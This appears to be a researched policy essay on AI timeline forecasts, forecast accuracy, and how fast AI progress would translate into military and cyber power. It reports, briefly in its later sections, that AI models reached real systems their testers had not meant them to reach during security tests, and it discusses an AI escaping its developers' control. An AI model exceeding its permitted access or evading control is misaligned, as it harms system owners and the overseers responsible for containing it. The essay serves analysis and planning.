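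The most likely year and the median can be far apart when a forecaster thinks a milestone could take decades. In August 2026, Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, gave a 10% chance that AI would automate coding by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030 and a 90% chance by October 2070.

The group's main milestone for most of 2026 was the automated coder, an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The table gives the dates by which Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo thought this AI had an even chance of arriving. The figures come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

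| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

New measurements explain only part of the April revision. METR had updated its test of how long a task AI can complete, and newer models had done well on it. The forecasters now thought this length doubled every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. But Kokotajlo also lowered the task length he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months if the doubling time is four months.

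The next large revision came on 10 November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their models, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%. In August Kokotajlo had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) before 2029 at 50%. In the November update, all the forecasters in the group thought an SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

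They reached the new date in several ways. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027, and extending employees' estimates of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of their existing model that reproduced the 1.7-fold speed-up gave a median of February 2027. Requiring those runs to also match a smaller speed-up in May gave a later date.

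Most of these methods depend on recent data from one company, so they do not provide independent confirmation. Selecting the matching runs also relies on the structure of a model that had just failed badly. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure but could not reach strong conclusions. The measurement may account for part of the surprise. At the low end of METR's range, AI's own contribution would be a factor of only about 1.2. The November forecast is a reasonable response to important evidence, but a planner should expect it to change again.

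### Faults in the original model

Critics of the forecasting model behind *AI 2027* objected to its structure as well as its inputs. The forecasters gave about 40% weight to a curve on which each doubling of the task length that AI can handle takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months in total, so the curve reaches infinity around the start of 2029 however capable AI is at the beginning.

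A reader exposed the problem by changing the starting task length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The model still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date for a superhuman coder, although the median moved to 2035. The 10% figure strongly affected the results, yet the model included no uncertainty about it. The forecasters supported the figure partly by pointing to faster doublings in 2024 and 2025, but a single shift to a faster, steady rate would explain those equally well.

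A curve that reaches infinity can still be a useful approximation over a short period, and the model switched to a different method once AI reached the milestone. But its forecasters needed to show that each doubling would take less time than the last, and they had little evidence for this. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms, and a later version allowed for uncertainty in the 10% figure. Lifland and Kokotajlo have acknowledged that a graph they shared showed the wrong curve. By early 2026, AI's coding ability was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a correctly drawn central forecast, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph.

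By August 2026 the group considered it a huge weakness that nobody knew what task length an automated coder would need. It added a simpler method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's central estimates were that AI multiplied their speed by 2, that the multiplier minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a multiplier of 20. The multiplier minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months and gives a date of May 2028.

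This version lets readers see which inputs matter. If AI currently makes programmers only 1.04 times as fast, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lower bound, the same calculation gives spring 2030. If it makes them 4 times as fast, the average that Anthropic's staff reported in April, the calculation gives September 2027. Different estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers today can therefore shift the forecast by more than two and a half years.

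### What the revisions show

Frequent revision shows that forecasters are responding to evidence, but not that they are interpreting it correctly. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later after publishing *AI 2027*, then earlier during 2026. A group interested only in raising the alarm would have had little reason to move them later. Ray Kurzweil has kept the same date for human-level AI since 1999, which makes his forecast easy to score but gives little indication of how he would respond to contrary evidence.

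A good forecaster's next revision should be hard to predict, because anyone who expects new evidence to move a date earlier should move it now. The project moved its dates earlier three times in 2026, which is weak evidence that it was reacting too slowly. Mowshowitz likewise argues that people should have made many of the November revisions months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing how fast they were progressing. He also worries that some people are now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default.

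Forecasters who constantly revise their dates can also escape a bad record if people remember only the latest one. Scoring each forecast as it stood when it was made prevents this. Lifland and Kokotajlo did so for *AI 2027* in February 2026 and found that progress on its quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised their estimate to about 75%, and by August the group's estimate was 70–90%.

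These grades depend on how the graders combine the results. The February figure averages over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and taking the median gives 84%. Individual results are more informative than the overall grade. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but its valuation was well behind. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, AI's score in the scenario rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%.

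The measure most relevant to a takeoff, AI's contribution to software research, changed the most. In February it was behind the scenario, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. In November the group put it five months ahead. Some of the change must be real, but the November figure also rests on METR's evidence instead of the group's earlier estimates. The project's forecasters have therefore tracked revenue much better than the quantity that would drive an intelligence explosion.

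### Where named forecasters stand

Among current forecasts that give a clear probability, the one with the shortest timeline is from Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI and later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that he sees a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if there is no slowdown. He also sees a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

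Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him, forecasts superintelligence by 2030. The forecast is more notable because Patel had spent a year and a half stressing how much weak learning abilities hold current models back. The mathematician Olle Häggström was already shortening his timelines when he heard the interview. In *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), he writes that the changes could come within months.

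These views have reached defence readers. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, published by the news outlet Defense One on 19 November, reports experts as saying that superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year". That phrase gives the early end of a range, so it is compatible with a chance of 1 in 20 as well as Christiano's 1 in 3.

Ege Erdil, an economist of AI who co-wrote the review of explosive growth, is more sceptical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that leaves AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

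| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 10 November | SAR probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Paul Christiano | 16 November | 1 in 3 chance within a year of superintelligence able to overthrow the government |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | 18 November | Chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% |
| Dwarkesh Patel | 24 November | Superintelligence by 2030 |
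| Daniel Kokotajlo | 27 November | More than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | 27 November | About 20% chance of the same; even odds of full automation by 2040 |

Other sceptics, such as Ramez Naam, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, mostly dispute the strength of the feedback loop or its effect on the world, and do not give a comparable date. Erdil's forecast is more useful because it includes a probability. He also makes predictions for 2027 that anyone can check, including AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

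Kokotajlo and Erdil think that the gap between 20% and 50% is not huge, and that either probability calls for serious preparation. Even the outcome would be only weak evidence of whose judgement is better. If the explosion happens before 2029, a planner who had trusted them equally should trust Kokotajlo about 2.5 times as much as Erdil, since 50% is 2.5 times 20%. If it does not, the planner should trust Erdil about 1.6 times as much as Kokotajlo, since Erdil gave that outcome 80% and Kokotajlo at most 50%.

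Counting the people who shortened their timelines in November would overstate the evidence, because many of them were responding to the same METR assessment, and Häggström was also responding to Christiano. Several experts who reach the same conclusion from one report provide much less evidence than several who reach it from separate data.

### What surveys and panels expect

Larger groups expect much longer timelines. The main source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly questions AI experts, superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and members of the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel answered questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional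 at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. A news report that "experts expect AGI in 2050" would leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Multiplying the medians gives the typical expert roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

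The question asks when most panellists will agree that AGI exists, which could be later than when it first exists. The institute originally presented a 2025 result from a similar question as the probability of rapid AI progress, although the question had asked what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030. It corrected the report after readers objected.

Some of the panel's near-term answers imply a sharp slowdown. Experts gave AI an even chance of completing eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and superforecasters gave it the same chance by 2028. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes at that success rate. Reaching eight hours would take about 1.4 more doublings in task length. Even at the older rate of one doubling every seven months, that would happen in early 2027,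 and at the faster recent rate, in autumn 2026.

The panel has moved in the same direction as the individual forecasters. It rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. In nine months the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. In a newer round in May and June, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, both groups thought a major harmful event caused by AI was more likely than not by 2050. Both rounds came before the November evidence, so they are a poor guide to what these people believe now.

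### How forecasts have scored

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with events and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most, and his comparison includes some of his own wrong forecasts.

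| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
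| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly a low benchmark score can rise, since going from 10% to 20% may take no more progress than going from 2% to 4%.

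The first reason suggests that counting the misses makes the forecasters look worse than they were. If one trend continued when most forecasters expected it to slow, they would get many benchmark questions wrong at once, which would be closer to one mistake than to ten. Forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. The scores are good evidence against the common claim that AI forecasts of the last two years were mostly hype, but weaker evidence that forecasters will keep underestimating AI.

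An older tournament had similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers forecasts that 169 domain experts and superforecasters made in 2022. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
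| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They therefore did not underestimate technology in general, even though they underestimated AI. Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions, so the superforecasters did poorly on AI but well on other questions.

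Individual participants did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat this rule. For questions about the next year or two, a planner should therefore start with the trend and ask anyone who departs from it to explain why.

### Whether a good record carries over

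Accuracy in forecasting AI benchmarks and revenue does not reliably show who is right about an intelligence explosion. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on the risk of human extinction or other catastrophes by 2100. Participants had similar scores and only 38 questions had been resolved, so this is only weak evidence that forecasting skill doesn't matter. But nobody can yet use the scores to choose between optimists and pessimists.

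Forecasting benchmarks and revenue also takes different skills from forecasting a takeoff. Benchmarks and revenue have a history, so people who extend the right trend do well. A takeoff would change how progress happens, and the main dispute is whether progress would speed up or slow down once AI did most of the research. Von Foerster's curve would have scored well on population totals for decades, even though it wrongly assumed that population growth would keep accelerating.

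Todd ranks *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, among the most accurate forecasts of the period, yet the project gave little chance to the acceleration that METR then reported. This error shows that people can forecast sales and benchmark scores well while misjudging how AI affects the pace of research. It does not support those who doubt that an explosion is coming, because the project expected too little acceleration.

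More data may not end the disagreement either. METR had found that even people who accepted the measurements disagreed strongly about what such results would imply. In August 2025 METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters how much acceleration they would expect if AI achieved various hypothetical test results. Such conditional questions are valuable because they separate disagreement about the facts from disagreement about what follows from them.

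AI systems can now produce forecasts too, but they face the same difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems probably match superforecasters on its standard test. That result may not carry over to takeoff forecasts, which involve unusual questions, such as what would happen if some other event came first. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that forecasters still need to learn how much AI performance declines on such questions.

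A forecaster's good record should count for a fair amount on the question of when AI will be able to automate research, because that depends partly on trends that forecasters have already predicted well or badly. It should count for much less on how fast progress would go afterwards, where estimates of the returns to research and of the need for compute are more informative than a record.

### What forecasters stand to gain

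AI companies attract money, staff and customers when people expect rapid progress, so their leaders have a reason to exaggerate, but also to play down progress that would bring stricter rules. The AI Forecast Ledger, a small website that tracks high-profile public predictions, marks four of its five settled forecasts as misses. The misses include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and the forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90% of code by then.

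The site chooses predictions for their prominence, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about company leaders in general. Amodei's prediction also missed fairly narrowly at his own company, where AI wrote over 80% of approved code by May 2026. Todd suggests assuming that what company leaders promise in six months will take six to eighteen. That rule comes from a period of unusually fast progress, so delays may be longer when progress is slower.

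Investors who own shares in AI companies gain when others are optimistic about AI, and those who have bet against the shares gain from doubt. Safety organisations benefit from alarm, because donors and officials give more attention to a danger that seems close. The AI Futures Project used its November forecast to call for an urgent pause or slowdown. Its forecasters may sincerely want a pause because they expect superintelligence soon, but readers should assess the forecast and the policy separately.

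Professional sceptics also have a stake in their views, since a writer known for saying that AI is overhyped would lose readers and reputation by conceding that it is not. Sceptics can avoid being proved wrong by never giving a date or a probability, just as believers can by repeatedly postponing the date.

Predictions that go against a forecaster's interests deserve somewhat more weight. Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but gave his forecast as a private citizen, wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect them from theft. That would be costly for OpenAI, but many people would expect this position from someone who has spent his career on AI safety, so it does not settle whether his 1 in 3 estimate is right.

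A forecaster's motives are a better reason to check a forecast than to reject it. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and an investor in AI, was one of the few people to predict that AI would succeed on unsolved mathematics problems. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, even though he had the more obvious financial reason to exaggerate.

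## Judge how fast AI gains would become military power

If the short timelines are right and a company has a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027, that would not immediately make any country's armed forces stronger. They would still need access to the model, computers cleared for secret data, software connecting the model to their own systems, tests, training and new plans for fighting. Many uses would also need new equipment. The delay could range from days to more than a decade, depending mainly on whether they do.

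### From a model to a military capability

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND told a US Senate subcommittee that governments face a difficulty because they do not develop this technology themselves. He said they need enough computing power, the right networks and operators who are free to experiment to find military uses for it. The table shows where better AI would help.

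| Step | Does better AI shorten it? | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | No, and stronger models may come with tighter restrictions | Contracts and agreement on permitted uses |
| Secure computing | A little, if the same work needs fewer chips | Sites, power and security approval |
| Integration | Yes, because most of it is programming | Getting into old systems and their makers' data |
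| Testing | Partly, through simulation | Live trials |
| Training | A little | Exercises with whole units |
| Doctrine | A little, through war games | Commanders changing how they fight |
| Production | Yes for design, much less for building | Factories, materials and skilled workers |

Governments can get access to new AI models very quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its public release (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The Pentagon plans to bring new models to GenAI.mil, its generative AI platform, ExecutiveGov reports. But companies control the supply, and OpenAI gives only approved security users the version of GPT-6.2 that refuses fewer hacking requests (Thesis9, 2026, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*).

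Secure computing takes longer, though the installation can be small. Todd estimates that one H100 chip can run about ten AI workers of GPT-5's ability, so 100,000 workers would need 10,000 chips and about 15 megawatts. xAI brought more than nine times that much power online in 122 days. Newer models may need more chips per worker, but a defence ministry would probably still wait longer for security approval than for electricity.

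Better AI should shorten integration more than any other step, but armed forces will have to repeat the work as models improve. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* cites the AI Security Institute's February estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, the length would grow about 34-fold during a two-year contract. Armed forces that cannot easily swap one model for another would soon be using an obsolete one.

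Testing is harder to speed up. The US Department of Defense requires its weapons programmes to go through six phases of cybersecurity testing, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). AI could shorten the early search for weaknesses in a design, but the process ends with simulated attacks on a unit that has already received the equipment and trained with it. AI could also run thousands of trials on a digital twin, a virtual copy of a weapon, but GAO found that few programmes have one.

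### Cyber operations

Hacking needs almost no new hardware, so it avoids most of these delays. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results of the institute's hardest test so far, in which models tried to take over a simulated company network without human help. The network had stronger security than the one an AI model first beat in April, and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin gives the times and costs.

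| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median cost, a thousand successful runs would come to $168,000 in computing. The institute had spent five months building the network and expected AI to keep failing against it for much longer.

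The conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, though it did not give them any passwords. Thesis9 adds that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. The test did not measure whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do damage on a live network. There were also few runs. With a true success rate of 78%, twelve successes in a row would still happen about 5% of the time.

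Results on real software and hardware are less one-sided. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". The improvement is large, but the failure on the Elite challenges is evidence that the best-protected targets were still out of GPT-6 Astra's reach.

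Besides breaking into a network, the attacker in a military operation has to choose the target, find out what the network controls, keep the access secret until it is useful and accept the risk of retaliation. Better AI can help with the technical parts, but a government still has to decide whether to attack.

Criminals and other attackers have fewer decisions to make before adopting AI than armed forces do, so their behaviour gives a rough idea of how long adoption takes without those extra decisions. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months. By late September observers had seen no matching rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked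 rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

The attackers did not need the best models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributed their lower costs largely to hacking software combined with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new. This agrees with the NCSC's view, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), that AI is highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient but unlikely to change their goals. So far AI has mostly let attackers do familiar things more often, which endangers poorly protected organisations but is far from a new kind of warfare.

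### Ships, aircraft and missiles

New equipment takes much longer. GAO's July 2026 assessment of 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapons programmes, including ships, aircraft, missiles and satellites, found that major programmes now take an average of just over 12 years from their start to deliver a first usable capability. The table includes an earlier GAO comparison of two submarine programmes (Defense One, 2023) and results from other audits.

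| Programme | Record | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 43 major programmes already in use | 11 years on average from start to first usable capability | GAO |
| 17 major programmes still in development | Over 12 years expected on average | GAO |
| First Virginia-class attack submarine, delivered in 2004 | 7 years and 4 months to build | Defense One |
| First Columbia-class missile submarine | At least 18 months behind its contracted delivery date | GAO |
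| Coast Guard patrol cutter | First ship delayed by more than 5 years | GAO |
| Army augmented-reality headset | Not operational after three attempts in 8 years | GAO |
| Control system for GPS satellites | Over 13 years and $7 billion before an official recommended cancelling it | GAO |

An average programme started in 2028 in response to the arrival of superintelligence would produce its first usable equipment in 2039 or 2040. Most of the major weapons American forces will have in 2028 are already in service or well advanced in development. A planner who takes a short timeline seriously therefore has to prepare mainly with existing equipment.

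AI could shorten these programmes. GAO blames many of the delays on immature technology, faulty software and poor test results. The Navy cut its new frigate programme from 20 ships to two after years of unstable designs. Better AI might have helped with all these problems. But if design, software and paperwork took up half of an 11-year programme and AI made them ten times faster, the programme would still take about six years, because the other half would take as long as before.

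Submarine construction shows that production can be slow even when the design is finished. The Virginia class has been in service since 2004, so its builders already know how to make it. Yet as of June 2025 they were completing about one boat a year against a target of two, according to The Maritime Executive's *GAO Critical of US Navy Saying Submarines Are Idle*. One of the builders had moved workers from the Virginia class to the Columbia class, so speeding up one programme risked slowing the other, and a better design tool would not increase the number of trained welders. Missiles already in production also avoid the long development period, but their output still depends on factories and parts.

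Since 2018 the Pentagon has put some programmes on a fast track that should take no more than five years, but 18 of the 40 that entered it by 2025 did so with several immature technologies. The armed services began a new round of reforms in 2025. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published on 3 December 2026, found that their plans followed some of leading companies' practices but did not fully give managers the power to make trade-offs.

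These averages are a poor guide to cheap drones built from commercial parts, and they do not apply to software updates for weapons already in service. Apart from hacking, the earliest military gains would therefore probably come from better software in existing equipment and from faster intelligence analysis, planning and supply.

### Whether a short lead could be decisive

Some forecasters expect even a brief lead in AI to settle a conflict. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who imagined that AGI would bring "a decisive and overwhelming military advantage". In *AI 2027*, officials worry that a six-month lead in AI might leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". Mitre raises the possibility of a "splendid first cyber strike", in which AI finds and exploits so many weaknesses that the enemy cannot respond.

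A lead in AI is useful only if its owner can turn it into military power before a rival catches up. Six months is ample time to run a cyber operation but far too short to build a fleet. The gap may also close quickly. In tests during 2025, open-weight models, which anyone can run, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking, and the AI Security Institute has since measured smaller gaps. It warns that these results do not predict how soon open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

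Believers in a decisive lead reasonably reply that the same six months would matter more in an intelligence explosion. If research were running ten times faster, a rival six months behind would be missing five years of ordinary progress. That could produce a very large gap in software and scientific knowledge, but not the same gap in ships and missiles unless the leader also found a way to build them much faster.

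The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would let one nuclear power safely attack another. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that nobody could test a disarming first strike under real conditions. The defender could also use decoys, move weapons unpredictably, keep critical systems off networks and find other ways to deliver warheads. A strike that nearly succeeds may be a catastrophe for the attacker. If an attacker had an independent 99% chance of disabling each of 100 weapons, it would have only a 37% chance of disabling them all.

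That calculation depends on the weapons failing independently. A single flaw in a shared command system could disable many at once, and AI is getting much better at finding flaws. But the recent network tests provide little evidence that AI could disable a nuclear force this way, because they involved no active defenders and none of the precautions that Fearon describes. His argument is convincing for nuclear powers with well-protected weapons, but much less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons or for anyone worried about attacks that stop short of war.

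False beliefs about a lead could be dangerous even if Fearon is right. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the same volume, argues that leaders act on what they think a rival's AI can do. A government that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack first, even if the threat was imaginary. It would struggle to learn the truth because, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out, civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. Satellites that can count missile silos cannot show what a data centre's software can do.

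Kreps and colleagues also disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period when nobody knows how capable a rival's AI is, so a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks racing makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. The events of 2026 support Brundage's view. Progress at Anthropic accelerated, but the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the faster progress did not come with more transparency for outsiders. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security tests.

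### Whether organisation decides who benefits

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who helped to edit that volume, studied how earlier military technologies spread. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argued that the countries that benefit most are those that can afford an innovation and reorganise their forces around it. Inventing it first is often not enough. The British navy had the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but by the Second World War the American and Japanese navies were making better use of carriers as an independent striking force.

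The Army's augmented-reality headset fits his argument. The United States had the money and the technology companies, yet three efforts did not give soldiers a headset they could use in combat. The Pentagon has similar trouble with software. According to GAO, a March 2025 memorandum from the Secretary of Defense acknowledged that the department had struggled to move away from a buying process designed for hardware. Access to a better AI model would not remove either problem.

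Horowitz's theory also predicts that a technology will spread rapidly when it is cheap and requires little reorganisation. A small group of hackers using a cheap open model meets both conditions. The need to reorganise therefore greatly slows changes in how a large force fights, but does little to delay its enemies' attacks on its computers.

Lindsay is more sceptical. In an essay published by Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, he puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero". He uses AGI to mean a single system that exceeds people at every kind of thinking. He argues that AI does not care about anything, so people will still have to supply the goals and values that guide a war. He also suspects that arms manufacturers, AI companies and officials exaggerate the threat because it helps them sell products and policies.

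His account of these incentives is fair, but it does not support such a confident forecast. An AI system can be dangerous without values of its own once someone gives it a goal. In the UK test, the models pursued a goal for hours without help, which weakens Lindsay's claim that only people can supply the judgement linking observation to action. However, the test was a simulation with no opponent, and people had chosen the goal.

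Lindsay is more persuasive about ordinary failures. He warns of commanders who trust automated systems too much, governments that start wars because they expect AI to win them quickly, and armed forces that spend on AI at the expense of their personnel. An overconfident government could make any of these mistakes with today's models, without AGI, and would be more likely to make them if it believed a singularity forecast too readily.

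### What could change besides weapons

A powerful new weapon is only one of the five problems on Mitre's list. AI could also alter the balance of power gradually, such as by making forces easier to find or favouring large numbers of cheap weapons over a few precise ones. This shift would depend on how widely armed forces adopted AI, so the long lead times for equipment would apply in full.

The other problems Fearon raises could arrive sooner. AI could act as a "malicious mentor", explaining to untrained people how to make dangerous weapons. Fearon considers this spread of destructive ability a greater threat than war between major powers. The spread would bypass military procurement, although anyone following the advice would still need materials and practical skill.

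AI could also become an actor in its own right if a system escaped its developers' control and operated across the internet. In the summer's incidents, models entered real systems that their testers had not meant them to reach. They mostly got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords, so the incidents are better evidence of poor containment than of superhuman hacking. The last problem Mitre lists is that the AI race itself could make countries less secure. Fear of falling behind is enough to cause this, even without a technical breakthrough.

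### Who can avoid the delays

Slow adoption protects a country only if its opponents are slow too. An attacker who breaks a victim's network by mistake loses little, but a defender whose AI agent makes the same mistake may shut down a hospital or an air base. Dave Chismon of the NCSC warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. If a military takes two years to approve an AI system for its own networks, its enemies can use AI against those networks in the meantime.

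AI also threatens systems that are already weak. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that NCSC head Richard Horne blamed the danger on old vulnerabilities that AI can now find on a huge scale. A defence ministry can start fixing these before it adopts advanced AI.

Private companies could move faster than any government. Mitre asks what Washington would do if a company announced that it could produce the equivalent of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human programmers. The company would already have the model, the chips and engineers who knew how to use them, and it would not need an army to conduct cyber operations. It would have no purchasing process to go through, so the main restraints would be the law and its own policies.

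A rival state could shorten some of the hardware delays too. GAO's figures cover American programmes, and another government might have spare shipyards, accept weaker testing or cancel fewer projects midway. If AI made good designs easy to produce, the country that could build them soonest would have the advantage. The United States could then lead in AI and still field new ships and missiles more slowly than a rival.

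## Turn disputed forecasts into defence plans

Forecasters are unlikely to settle in time whether or when AI will take over most AI research, so defence planners have to look for measures that make sense under several forecasts. If that shift happens in 2027, a military network that needs three years of security work will not be ready. But a government that pays for a crash programme to prepare for a shift that never comes will have less money for the ships and missiles it already knew it needed.

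Planners can describe a few different futures, give each a range of probabilities, and work out which decisions they must make before the evidence arrives. In March 2026, Senator Jim Banks urged the Pentagon to do something similar. In a letter his office published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), he wrote that nobody knows whether AI will match people at AI research quickly or slowly, and that it would be wise to prepare for a variety of possibilities.

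### Four scenarios

Two scenarios are worth separating only if they would lead a planner to do different things. The table describes four possible courses of AI progress up to the end of 2028. The probabilities are illustrative.

| Scenario | AI progress to the end of 2028 | Main consequence for defence | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid acceleration | AI does nearly all AI research and progress keeps speeding up | Much better hacking and planning software every few weeks, but hardly any new ships or missiles | 10–60% |
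| Steady fast progress | Research continues at about the pace of late 2026 | Software contracts go out of date before they end | 20–60% |
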